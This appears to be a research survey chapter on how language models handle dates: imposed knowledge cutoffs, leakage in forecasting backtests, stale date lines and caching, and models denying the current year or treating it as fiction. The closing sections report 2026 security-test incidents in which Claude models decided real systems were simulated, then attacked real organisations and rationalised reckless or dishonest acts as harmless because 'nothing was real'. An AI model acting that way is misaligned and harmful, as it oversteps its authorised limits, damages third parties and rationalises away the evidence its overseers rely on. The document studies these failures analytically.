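A prompt can also tell a model that its knowledge ends earlier than it really does. This is a stricter demand than limiting a question to a past year, because the model has to leave later events out of its reasoning as well as its answer. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested it with prompts such as "your memory ends on December 31", followed by a year. They used three kinds of question:

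- 675 about facts that had changed, such as who is US president
- 303 about words that were new or had gained a new meaning, such as "TikTok", which in 2010 would have suggested a ticking clock
- 689 about things that a later event had affected without appearing in the question

One question of the last kind is when the Tokyo Olympics take place, given a cutoff of 2018. The Games took place in 2021 because of the pandemic, but somebody in 2018 would have answered 2020.

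For facts and later consequences, the researchers counted a success when the model switched from its normal answer to the one that fit the earlier cutoff. For word meanings, they checked whether the model's definition moved closer to the older one.

| | Changed facts | Word meanings | Consequences of later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three models without reasoning | 82.5% | 70.0% | 19.2% |
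| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1% | 66.7% | 72.3% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89.9% | 56.8% | 47.8% |

A direct fact is easier to suppress because the question is about that fact. If a model is told its cutoff is 2022 and asked to name the US president, it can infer that Trump's second term began later and choose Biden, whose presidency is also in its training data. The Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to identify that "2021" depends on a postponement, infer that the cause came after 2018, and work out what people expected at the time. If it misses any of these steps, it gives the date in its training data. This probably explains why the reasoning models did much better on consequences but little better on direct facts.

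The 19.2% figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reused the same material but kept only the factual and consequence questions that all its models could answer correctly without a cutoff. With the same prompt and measure, GPT-4o succeeded on 56.7% of the consequence questions, compared with 14.4% in the earlier study. Consequence questions were still harder than direct factual ones for all three models, but by only 8 to 17 percentage points.

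Asai and colleagues also found that a short reminder to restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their years before answering helped the model. By a stricter measure, which required the correct answer for the cutoff, GPT-4o's success on consequences rose from 50.5% to 66.4%. The instruction "Let's think step by step" lowered success to 25.1%, possibly because the model brought up later events as it reasoned. That instruction barely affected gpt-oss-120b, which already reasons before it answers.

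Even when asked directly, Llama 3.3 70B often failed to suppress its knowledge of events after its stated cutoff. When asked whether a named battle or other historical event had ever happened, it should have answered "No" if the event came after that cutoff. It did so 67% of the time when the cutoff was in the year of the event, and 75% of the time when the cutoff was nine years earlier.

### Forecasting tests on past events

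These failures matter for backtesting when researchers ask about events from before a model's cutoff and tell the model to behave as if it didn't know the outcomes.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models about 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some had resolved before the models' cutoffs and the rest after them. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If that worked, they should have done equally well on both groups. The researchers used the Brier score,

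> Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics, where it closed 33%, perhaps because news coverage makes political outcomes harder to suppress. Human forecasters found the two groups about equally difficult, with scores of 0.232 and 0.243.

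Reading the models' reasoning did not reliably reveal the problem. Models trained for reasoning did not refer to later events in 98.8% of their reasoning texts, yet they had a larger gap than the others. In a more obvious case, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023, citing ratifications by Turkey and Hungary that it was not supposed to know about.

The 52% may overstate the leak. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved after their cutoffs, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions. Models have more information about the background to events near their cutoff, and a simple comparison of earlier and later questions can't distinguish that legitimate advantage from a leak.

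The change in error at a model's cutoff supports Li and colleagues' conclusion better than the 52% does, because background knowledge should fade gradually while memorised outcomes stop abruptly. They found sudden rises in error of about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 at September 2024 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 at January 2025. However, when Zhang and Stadie looked for such jumps in leading models, they found one clear case and no significant leak in five other models that a simple comparison would have flagged.

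They also explain why partly suppressing an outcome isn't enough. Suppose that a model's forecast is a mixture of an honest forecast h and the outcome y it remembers, with weight w on the memory:

> p = (1 − w)h + wy, so (p − y)² = (1 − w)²(h − y)²

If a model would forecast 40% without remembering the outcome, and the event happened, its squared error would be 0.36. Giving the remembered outcome half the weight (w = 0.5) raises the forecast to 70%, and the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. A prompt that halved the influence of a fully remembered outcome would therefore still leave three quarters of the unfair advantage.

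In some tests, stating the date led models to use knowledge they were not supposed to use. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models monthly snapshots of US economic data and asked them for market predictions. The prompts included the true date, no date, or a date shifted by five and a half years. Adding the true date made all six models from 2026 more pessimistic about crisis months relative to calm ones. It had no clear effect on the three models from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. When the date was false, the pessimism tended to follow the date instead of the data. A prompt that begins "It is September 2008" may therefore lead a newer model to use what it knows about the financial crisis, including what came next.

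Other researchers no longer rely on an instruction alone. *TEMPO* (2026) describes using rewards to train models to use only evidence from before a given cutoff. The method in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's explanation into claims and keeps only those that pass a date check. Li and colleagues recommend testing only on events after every model's cutoff. Zhang and Stadie would keep tests on past events if researchers can measure the leak, either from a jump at a known cutoff or by comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events.

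## Outdated dates and the passing of time in long sessions

An outdated date was correct when a person or program entered it, while a false date, like the 1963 date that Zahran and colleagues gave Llama 3.2, was wrong from the start. The current date must be later than an outdated date, but it could be earlier or later than a false one.

Outdated dates are harder to notice than missing ones, partly because a model that already has a date rarely checks for another. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a clock tool and a question that depended on the date. The four models with visible reasoning called the clock in 157 of 168 replies when the prompt had no date, but in 30 of 168 when the user's message included one. The date in that message was correct, but an outdated one would probably discourage checking just as much.

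An outdated date also tends to look consistent with the rest of the prompt. Llama 3.1's default date, 26 July 2024, is seven months after the cutoff printed above it, which is a normal deployment gap. On 5 December 2026, the default was more than two years and four months behind, but it still looked consistent with the cutoff. If a user asked that day whether a warranty ending in March 2026 was still valid, the model could correctly compare the warranty's end date with the default date and wrongly answer yes.

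### How a date line becomes outdated

Some dates are fixed in software. The Open LLM Leaderboard's testing program had no setting for the date, so its September 2024 run of Llama 3.2 used the template's fallback date, which was nine weeks old. Meta had released the model two days before the run, so the date in the prompts was two months before the model's release. OpenAI's simple-evals also uses a fixed date, 1 April 2024.

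Zahran and colleagues found more fixed dates when they checked 16 recent conference papers. The code for three of them could insert a fixed date from 2025 that the paper did not mention. A fourth paper relied on an old release of Transformers that triggers the July 2024 fallback. A fixed date can be useful in a test because it keeps the prompt the same between runs, but in a product it becomes more outdated every day.

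Developers also type dates by hand. A developer who writes "Today is 3 March 2026" while testing a prompt will see correct answers that day and may never look at the line again.

Other dates become outdated during a conversation. A model keeps nothing between requests, so the software resends the whole conversation with every new message. It can update the date line each time or leave the old one in place. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a resumed conversation normally keeps its original system prompt until the software replaces the history with a summary. Any date in that prompt would be as old as the conversation.

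An agent that works past midnight has a smaller version of the problem. Its date line is then a day behind, which is enough to make it put the wrong date on a log file or fetch the wrong day's sales.

### Prompt caching and the date

Updating an outdated date line can be expensive, because cached calculations can't be reused for anything after the change. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a request to the company's API contains the tool descriptions, then the system prompt, then the messages. A new date in the system prompt therefore makes the API process the whole conversation again.

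For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read from the cache and $5 per million to write to it with the standard five-minute lifetime. If 100,000 tokens follow the date line, reading them from the cache costs 2 cents, while processing and storing them again when the line changes costs 50 cents. This happens once, at midnight, if the line shows only the day, but on every request if it includes the seconds.

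ClawSeed's *Prompt Cache Optimization* describes the second case. ClawSeed, a small open-source agent, began its prompt with the time to the second, so almost none of its requests could use the cache. Its developers moved the time to the start of each user message. Developers can also leave out the time and give only the date, or only the month and year where that is enough.

Caching is a weaker reason to keep an old date when someone resumes a conversation the next morning. Anthropic's cache entries expire after five minutes without use, or after an hour if the developer pays more, so by then the developer has to pay for the full text anyway.

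With newer Claude models, the API ties earlier reasoning to the exact text that came before it, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. If the software edits the date line, the API may reject the request or drop that reasoning, depending on the settings. Adding the new date at the end avoids both problems.

Claude Code leaves the date in its system prompt unchanged when midnight passes during a session, according to gu-log's *Inside Claude Code's Prompt Caching* (2026), a summary of a post by an Anthropic engineer. If the prompt gives the day as Tuesday, the software puts the new day in the next user message, inside a tag that marks it as a system reminder.

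In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave API developers a similar option, the mid-conversation system message. The software adds it after a user's message or a tool result, and it has the same authority as the system prompt. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* states that later system messages take precedence over earlier ones, so "It is now Wednesday" should override "Today is Tuesday".

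The same page warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message directly after a tool result, because Anthropic trained them to distrust instructions that arrive that way. An agent working overnight receives mostly tool results, so a date update at midnight could come right after one.

Intermediary software can also undo the savings from caching. LiteLLM's developers reported that an update to the gateway, which passes requests to different companies' models, had moved later system messages to the front of the prompt. For the customers who complained, the cache hit rate in active sessions fell from about 90% to 25–45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. The replies were still correct, so the problem was visible only in the cache figures and the bill.

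Leaving the date out keeps the prompt stable, but the model then doesn't know the date. The open-source agent OpenClaw did this, and its agents began to get the day of the week wrong. A later code change, *fix(system-prompt): hint session_status for date/time instead of embedding it*, added one line naming the tool to call for the time and an automatic test that fails if anyone puts the date back.

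### Why one date line cannot show elapsed time

Even a correct date line gives only the current date, and in a long session the model also needs the dates of earlier messages. Suppose a user writes "Remind me to ring the dentist tomorrow" on 14 November and returns to the conversation on 5 December. If the software still sends the old date line, the model will take today to be 14 November. If the software updates the line, the November message will appear below "Today is 5 December", and "tomorrow" will seem to mean 6 December.

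The length of a conversation doesn't show how much time has passed, because a token's position shows only its order in the text (*ChronoState*, 2026). The model can receive identical input whether a user replies after ten seconds or three weeks.

A timestamp on every message solves this, and it suits caching because earlier timestamps never need to change. *TIME* (2026) adds timestamps to user messages and represents silence with extra turns that contain only a time. *ChronoState* instead feeds the number of elapsed seconds into the network outside the prompt.

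Agents often already have some information about time. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can estimate their own running time, found such information in every log it examined, such as file dates and reports that a test had finished in 2.34 seconds. Many agents searched their own transcripts for it.

### Judging time from the length of a text

In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models connect the length of a text with the time it takes to produce. They showed six open models 300 pairs of replies of very different lengths and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. The prompt stated that the same model had written both at a constant speed.

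Other versions included timestamps. Some agreed with the reply lengths. Others were deliberately misleading and showed the longer reply finishing sooner, and in those cases the right answer followed the timestamps.

| Model | No time information | Matching timestamps | Misleading timestamps | Misleading timestamps and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.8% | 80.9% | 26.8% | 12.9% |
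| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.3% | 93.5% | 74.0% | 40.1% |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 91.5% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.1% |

The small model mostly went by length even when the timestamps contradicted it, while the reasoning model followed the timestamps almost every time.

Wang and colleagues also told models that the user was in a hurry. Replies became about 11% shorter on easy questions and 5.5% shorter on hard ones, with little loss of accuracy. In a game, the models had to find a bomb on a grid before it exploded, and every 500 tokens of reasoning used up five seconds. Llama 3.3 and QwQ wrote less as time ran out, but the length of Qwen 2.5 72B's output hardly changed.

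The researchers interpret these results as evidence that models have some awareness of passing time. A simpler explanation is that models have learned that longer texts take longer to write and that people in a hurry want short answers. The game displayed the remaining seconds at every step, so the models did not have to keep track of them. None of the three experiments tested whether models can track the time between messages, when there are no tokens to count.

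### Deciding whether old information is still good

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*. An agent that looked up a share price an hour ago should look it up again before answering a new question about it, but it doesn't need to look up the radius of the Earth twice. The researchers built 1,864 conversations from 76 scenarios in which an agent had used a tool before the user asked a follow-up question. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before that question.

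At least five people judged each version and chose between a new tool call and a direct answer. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference and scored 18 models by

> alignment = ½ × (share of tool calls where people wanted one + share of direct answers where people wanted one)

A model that always calls a tool gets 50%, as does one that never does.

Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved, but none scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often, both when people saw a need for it and when they didn't. The timestamps seem to have made the models more cautious in general without helping them much to distinguish stale information from current information.

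The models often seem to have left the timestamps out of their reasoning. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning texts contained a timestamp. Stating the length of the time gap directly improved scores only slightly, so difficulty with subtraction doesn't explain why they were low. Models also called tools more in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, as if the number of turns showed how old the information was.

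A general reminder about elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Fine-tuning on human preferences greatly improved open models of up to eight billion parameters, even on scenarios left out of training. The prompt already contained the necessary information, and the models had to learn when to use it.

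### Appointments that have already passed

The experiment by Su and colleagues shows that newer models can work out that a date has passed and still give advice that ignores it. In one of their Chinese conversations, a user books a health check for 6 May. The saved notes include preparation instructions and the user's plan to rest tonight and continue preparing tomorrow. On 5 June the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The conversation doesn't show whether the check took place.

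The researchers collected 940 replies to questions like this, asked from one or more days before the appointment to 120 days after it. A day before, the models correctly treated the appointment as upcoming. After it had passed, they still treated it as upcoming in 42 of the 92 scored replies for which they had called the clock. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this error in 20 of 24 such replies, and the newer V4.1-Flash in none of 21.

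In 342 of the 346 cases with visible reasoning, the model correctly reasoned that the appointment date had passed. In 116 of those 342, its final answer still treated the appointment as upcoming. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted in its reasoning that 6 May was over, but its reply advised the user to copy down the details for that day and try again tomorrow.

The researchers then compared different ways of giving the model the time against only offering it a clock tool. The table shows the number of replies that wrongly treated the appointment as upcoming.

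| What the software added | Clock tool only | With the addition | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's date in the user's message | 71 | 28 | 118 |
| A completed clock reading | 73 | 32 | 124 |
| Both dates and whether the appointment had passed | 73 | 0 | 123 |

The error was no less common after a longer absence, and when the conversation already contained a clock reading, it rose from 18 of 93 replies after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days. Su and colleagues suggest that models interpret "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes as relative to the day of the new question. The notes contained a ready-made plan for the evening, which made this mistake unusually easy, so it may be less common in ordinary conversations.

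Telling the models that the appointment had passed removed this error, but they could still wrongly assume that the user had attended, when the user might have missed or moved it. Once told, the models used wording associated with a completed event in 54% of replies. That count includes cautious phrases, so the share that made the wrong assumption is probably lower.

To supply the comparison, software must also identify which dates matter. A booking service can compare a stored appointment with the current time before every reply, but a general assistant would first have to find the "tomorrow" in a three-week-old message and work out which day it meant.

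## When a model disputes the date or takes it for fiction

A model given the correct date may still fail to treat it as the present. It may tell the user that it is an earlier year, go along with the date as part of a story or hypothetical exercise, or take the date as proof that somebody is testing it. Here, "test suspicion" means a model's stated belief that its situation is an evaluation, a simulation or a fiction.

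### Arguments about the year

The best-known denial came from the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, quoted the conversation. On 12 February, a Reddit user asked where the new Avatar film was showing. The chatbot replied that the film would not come out until 16 December 2022. When the user asked for the date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023.

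Fortune (2023) quotes a reply stating that the current date, 12 February 2023, came before the film's release date, 16 December 2022. When the user pointed out the contradiction, the chatbot changed the year, replying that it was 12 February 2022 and the film would open in about ten months. When the user's phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone had the wrong settings or a virus. It later accused the user of wasting its time and offered a button for admitting the mistake and apologising.

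The chatbot had the right date, so the error probably began with its first answer. Several users extracted what appear to be its instructions, according to which its internal knowledge ended in 2021, before the film came out. The claim that the film was "not yet released" contradicted the date, and the chatbot's later replies kept the claim over the date. A language model continues the text it is given, including its own earlier answers, so a mistake it has already stated can outweigh a correct date. The evidence is a single conversation, known from the user's screenshots. Willison thought the screenshots looked like a prank but judged them genuine because other users were getting similar replies.

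The visible reasoning in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* shows another way a model can come to deny the date. When the user wrote that it was 3 April 2025, the model compared this with its "internal clock", which supposedly gave 2024. It then listed possible explanations: a typo (which it considered most likely), a sincere mistake, a test, or a computer set to the wrong date. It did not list the possibility that its own year was wrong, even though it had no clock and had only guessed the year from its training.

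This kind of error can send users looking for faults that don't exist. Another person in the thread said they had asked an AI for help with a problem on a company network. The AI kept blaming the problem on an incorrect date on their system, and they took a while to realise that the AI had the date wrong.

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Gemini 3. In a post reprinted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he wrote that the model refused to believe it was 2025 and kept inventing reasons why he must be tricking it. When he showed it articles, pictures and image search results, the model called them AI-generated and pointed to small details that supposedly gave them away. Karpathy then noticed he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and conceded that he was right.

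Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* says the model's training data ended in 2024, while Google's published cutoff is January 2025. With either cutoff, the training data lacked most of 2025.

The model had some reason to trust search results more than pasted articles, because a user can forge an article or a screenshot, whereas search results reach the model through the company's own software. Its error was to treat a possible forgery as a certain one and then to find signs of forgery in genuine pictures.

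Karpathy also suspected that he had been using an earlier version with "a stale system prompt". If that prompt contained an old date, the model's response was more reasonable, because developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a user's messages. The outdated date line would then be the main cause of the episode, but his post doesn't establish whether the prompt contained one.

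### Denying the news

A model can also deny a recent event without giving a wrong year. On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 am Eastern time that day, Wired asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity why this had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* notes that Wired used the free default versions of the first three because most people use those.

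In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus reports that ChatGPT responded to a question about the capture with "That didn't happen," and attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also denied the capture. Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake.

Wired called the denials expected behaviour for models with a knowledge cutoff, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) instead attributes them to the software that decides when to search. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. A Perplexity spokesperson similarly told Wired that the company's system had flagged the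 question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computation on the answer.

The Tow Center retested with only one question, two days later, when many more pages about the capture were online, so the retest can't show exactly what went wrong on the first morning. The two explanations could also both be true, since the cutoff made an answer from memory wrong and, without a search, the error went uncorrected.

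Neither explains why the replies were so certain. A model whose data end in September 2024 has no record of an event in January 2026 whether or not it happened, so the missing record isn't evidence against the event. Perplexity's reply described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", which was true, but still told the user that claims of his capture probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. It would have been better to reply that it could not tell without searching, which is close to what Anthropic's prompts instruct Claude to say when search is off. CJR points out that a confident denial can also persuade users that somebody has deceived them, a harm that a merely outdated answer doesn't cause.

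### Going along with the date

Some models give the wrong date and treat the user's correction as hypothetical. In March 2025, a user reported in *Time craziness from the past* that Gemini 2.5 gave the date as May 2024. When the user said it was 29 March 2025, the model described this as a hypothetical future. It also called a screenshot of the user's phone "hypothetical".

Another Gemini user in the 2025 thread had a security camera picture whose date the model treated as wrong. The user played along and eventually got it to accept that the messages came from the future. Its replies then reconciled the two years by placing current events in April 2024 and describing the user as somehow sending information back from 2025.

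Gemini 3 Pro could treat the current date as fictional without showing this in its answer. In February 2026, jefftk compared the model's answers with the summaries of its reasoning that Google displays, in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*. When he asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning summary treated the 2026 dates on news pages as possible signs of satire or an alternate reality. When he asked about the leading language models, the reasoning summary described GPT-5.2, which already existed, as speculative.

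He also asked about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House. In its reasoning, the model called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and suggested that somebody was testing how it handled future scenarios. The prompt gave the current time as 12 February 2026, which the model took as further support for its theory. It then planned to answer as if the results were true and to add a disclaimer only if necessary.

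The date line therefore helped produce a normal answer while adding to the model's suspicion. Search had settled the matter for Karpathy, but it didn't here because the model treated the results as part of the simulation. A model that assumes its whole environment is artificial can explain away almost any evidence it gets from that environment.

For ordinary questions, the harm may be small. jefftk found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after using a lot of time and tokens on elaborate hypotheticals. Treating the situation as fictional matters more when the user needs real information. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a user who was converting a website with Google's programming tool when the model offered to add links supporting statements about a war. Every link led to a missing page, and the model said it had thought 2026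 was in the future. It may have invented the links because it took the task for fiction, where made-up references do no harm, but models also invent links for other reasons, and a model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause. When the user asked the Gemini app instead, it supplied several good, current links.

These are all reports from individual users, so they can't show how often the problem occurs. Access to search may explain more of the difference between open denial and silent pretence than the model version does. The silent pretence was reported in Gemini 3, but with search off, Karpathy's copy of Gemini 3 denied the date openly, as Gemini 2.5 had.

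Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* describes a related weakness, in which the model may fall back on its training data if a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for instance by stating that crabs have never existed. The guide recommends telling the model that the supplied context is the only source of truth for the session.

A correct date line may look much like the claim about crabs to a model that assumes it is 2024. Google's wording could make the model's answers follow the date, but it could also strengthen the impression that the date is part of an exercise. A developer could instead at least address the assumption that causes the mistake, by explaining that training ended some time ago, that people are using the model now, and that it should expect to see unfamiliar events and product names.

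### The faulty premise

The reasoning in these cases goes roughly like this:

1. My training data end in 2024.
2. This text has a date in 2026.
3. Therefore somebody invented the text.

The first two statements can both be true, but the conclusion follows only if today is no later than the end of the training data. That condition is false for almost every request a released model receives, because people use models after training ends. A model should therefore expect to see dates after its cutoff.

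The false premise may nevertheless reflect the training data accurately. In a collection of text that ends in 2024, every description of events in 2026 is a forecast, a piece of fiction or an error. A model trained on that collection could learn to associate later dates with invented content, since the collection contains hardly any exceptions. Genuine text with later dates reaches the model only when people start using it.

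Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much depends on this premise. Let t be the share of conversations that are tests, a the share of tests that contain a date after the cutoff, and b the share of ordinary conversations that contain one. Then

> P(test | later date) = t·a / (t·a + (1 − t)·b)

Suppose that 10% of conversations are tests and 30% of the tests contain a later date. If all ordinary conversations contain one too (b = 1), the chance that a conversation with a later date is a test is about 3%, down from 10% before the date is considered. If the model wrongly assumes that only 1% of ordinary conversations contain a later date (b = 0.01), its estimate would be 77%.

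These figures are only an illustration, but for any values of t and a, a later date can't raise the probability of a test above its starting value, t, if b is 1.

Surprising news can add to the suspicion. In the example about the vice president, the model listed a Trump victory and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in its reasoning as signs of a counterfactual scenario. Either event might have seemed unlikely beforehand, but so would some events in any two years of real history. A model that has missed two years of news should therefore expect to find some of it hard to believe.

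### The case for caution

Models encounter false dates. Zahran and colleagues put 1963 in a date line, and Jia shifted the dates in a forecasting test by five and a half years. Users write stories set in the future and play tricks on chatbots. Some have worse motives, such as wanting to make an expired permit look valid. A model that accepted every pasted article as genuine would be easy to fool, and image generators can now produce a convincing newspaper page.

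Anthropic stated in September 2026 that many of its training environments are simulations, and that its models may therefore tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of the episodes in one part of Claude Mythos 5's training, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on mock websites by pointing out that nothing was real.

So the suspicion can be reasonable, but what a model should do about it depends on how much harm each mistake could cause. Mistaking invented news for real news while correcting someone's spelling does almost no harm, but mistaking a real company for part of an exercise can seriously harm the company. A model that can't tell whether a situation is real should therefore act as though the consequences are real. Anthropic likewise considers it worrying when a model infers that aggressive actions are acceptable in a simulation, even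 if the model is right that it is in one.

A cautious model can use the date in the prompt and check it if much depends on the answer. It doesn't need to deny the date or treat it as fiction.

### A real environment mistaken for a simulation

The consequences were much more serious in security tests that Anthropic ran in 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes how three Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of information hidden on another machine. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests.

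One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, reasoned early in its run that its plan would be a real attack if this were the real internet, and that this would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. It didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, which verify a site's identity. The systems' calendars also gave the year as 2026, which the model took as proof that somebody had staged the environment. Both the certificate authorities and the year were genuine. Mythos 5 then published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and it gained access to a real company's data.

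The certificates may not be independent evidence, because an outdated sense of the year could also have affected how the model read them. A certificate shows when it was issued, so a genuine one from 2026 looks wrong to a model that assumes it is 2025. The same argument appeared in a later test in which Anthropic tried to provoke biased reasoning. The prompt gave the date as 1 August 2026, and the model reasoned that on the real internet "in reality (2025)", the certificates would have dates in 2025. The environment was a simulation this time, so the model's conclusion was correct even though its reasoning was bad.

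An unreleased research model came up with a similar theory in another incident. After losing contact with its target, it spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it had reached was real. At one point, it reasoned that the real date might not be June 2026 and that the test might be running in a "future-dated" sealed replica of the world. It eventually concluded that it was in a replica and broke into somebody else's system.

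In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. It wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. In September, it withdrew much of this defence, concluding that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the systems as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

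### How the models judged the evidence

As part of the reassessment, Anthropic showed a separate copy of Mythos 5 each piece of output that the original had received from the systems it was using, without the rest of the transcript. It asked the copy whether the output came from a real or a simulated system, then compared these judgements with what Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning at each action. It did the same for the research model, but only for the period in which that model was debating whether the internet was real.

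| | Claude Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning: real | 1% | 31% |
| Original reasoning: simulated | 72% | 38% |
| Original reasoning: ambiguous | Not listed | 24% |
| Original reasoning: no position | 27% | 7% |
| Separate copies: real | 79% | 66% |

For Mythos 5, the 1% is three actions. In one, the model wrote in its reasoning that a website's bot protection looked like the real internet, then backed away from this at the next action.

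The gap between 79% and 1% somewhat overstates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original model mentioned the subject only when it came up in its reasoning. The original's prompt also included a false statement that the model had no internet access, which it had some reason to believe and the copies did not see. The comparison for the research model is fairer because that model was already reasoning about the question, and it still shows a gap of 35 percentage points.

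Later replies suggest that Mythos 5's confidence did not come from the evidence alone. Anthropic paused the transcript and asked how likely it was that the target was real. The model answered 5%, citing fake certificates and a "simulated clock". When Anthropic asked why it would continue with a 5% risk, the model lowered the figure to 1–2% or less without any new evidence. In 56% of similar exchanges where the model had admitted some risk, it went back to being certain that nothing was real. It stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%.

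### Cause or excuse

If the 2026 date made the model believe it was in a simulation, and that belief caused the harmful actions, then evidence that the date was genuine should have changed both the belief and the actions. If the date was an excuse, the model would have continued the actions and given a different reason for them.

Several results suggest that Mythos 5 was using the idea that the systems were fictional as an excuse. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the systems were real. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still took the next step outside the exercise in about 45% of them, the same as before.

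The timing also suggests that the date was not the main cause. Anthropic paused the original run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the plan, about 88% of answers acknowledged that they might. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero for much of the rest of the run. Late in the run, after the software had replaced the conversation with a summary for the second time, it jumped to about 40%. The amount of the model's own work in its context changed between these points, but the year on the systems was 2026 throughout.

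Other models in the incidents behaved recklessly without supposing that they were in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, involved in a fourth incident that Anthropic found later, never described its surroundings as simulated, but it also treated other people's systems as part of the exercise.

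But belief did affect behaviour when the evidence was strong enough. When Anthropic added a line stating that a machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, and in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative instead. The research model gives clearer evidence. It had originally stopped after recognising a real company's name. Anthropic restarted it from that point with various changes and counted how often it backed off within ten turns.

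| Change to the transcript | Share of reruns in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's name and details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Neutral opening added to the model's reasoning | 14% |
| Opening stating that the environment is simulated | 0% |
| Opening stating that the environment is real | 100% |

Here the model's belief that it was in a simulation controlled its behaviour, at least at the two extremes. But the 5.5% also weakens Anthropic's July account, which presented the model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign. In most reruns, the same evidence was not enough to make the model stop.

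Pressure to finish the task seems to have made this model more willing to believe a theory that let it continue. When Anthropic rewrote the instructions so that the model could end a broken exercise without a penalty, it gave up within four turns of losing its target in every rerun. When Anthropic introduced the same option later, during the debate about whether the internet was real, the model gave up within ten turns in 40% of reruns.

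None of these experiments changed the date alone, so they can't isolate its effect. A direct test would rerun the transcripts with the systems' dates set to 2025, with the true dates, and with the true dates plus an explanation that training ended months earlier. If the model stopped after the explanation and no longer talked of a staged world, the date would have been a real cause. If it continued and relied on the certificates instead, the date would have been an excuse. For Mythos 5, the evidence suggests that the date helped make the theory plausible at first, and that the drive to complete the task then sustained the theory. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, but the date could have served as an excuse without such awareness.

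Newer models do better on Anthropic's tests, though they still make the mistake. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only in runs where they had said the environment was a simulation. Suspicion of a test therefore went along with worse behaviour, whereas developers usually worry that it will make a model behave better and the test misleading. However, the results are hard to apply to real systems because the models were right that the environment was simulated.

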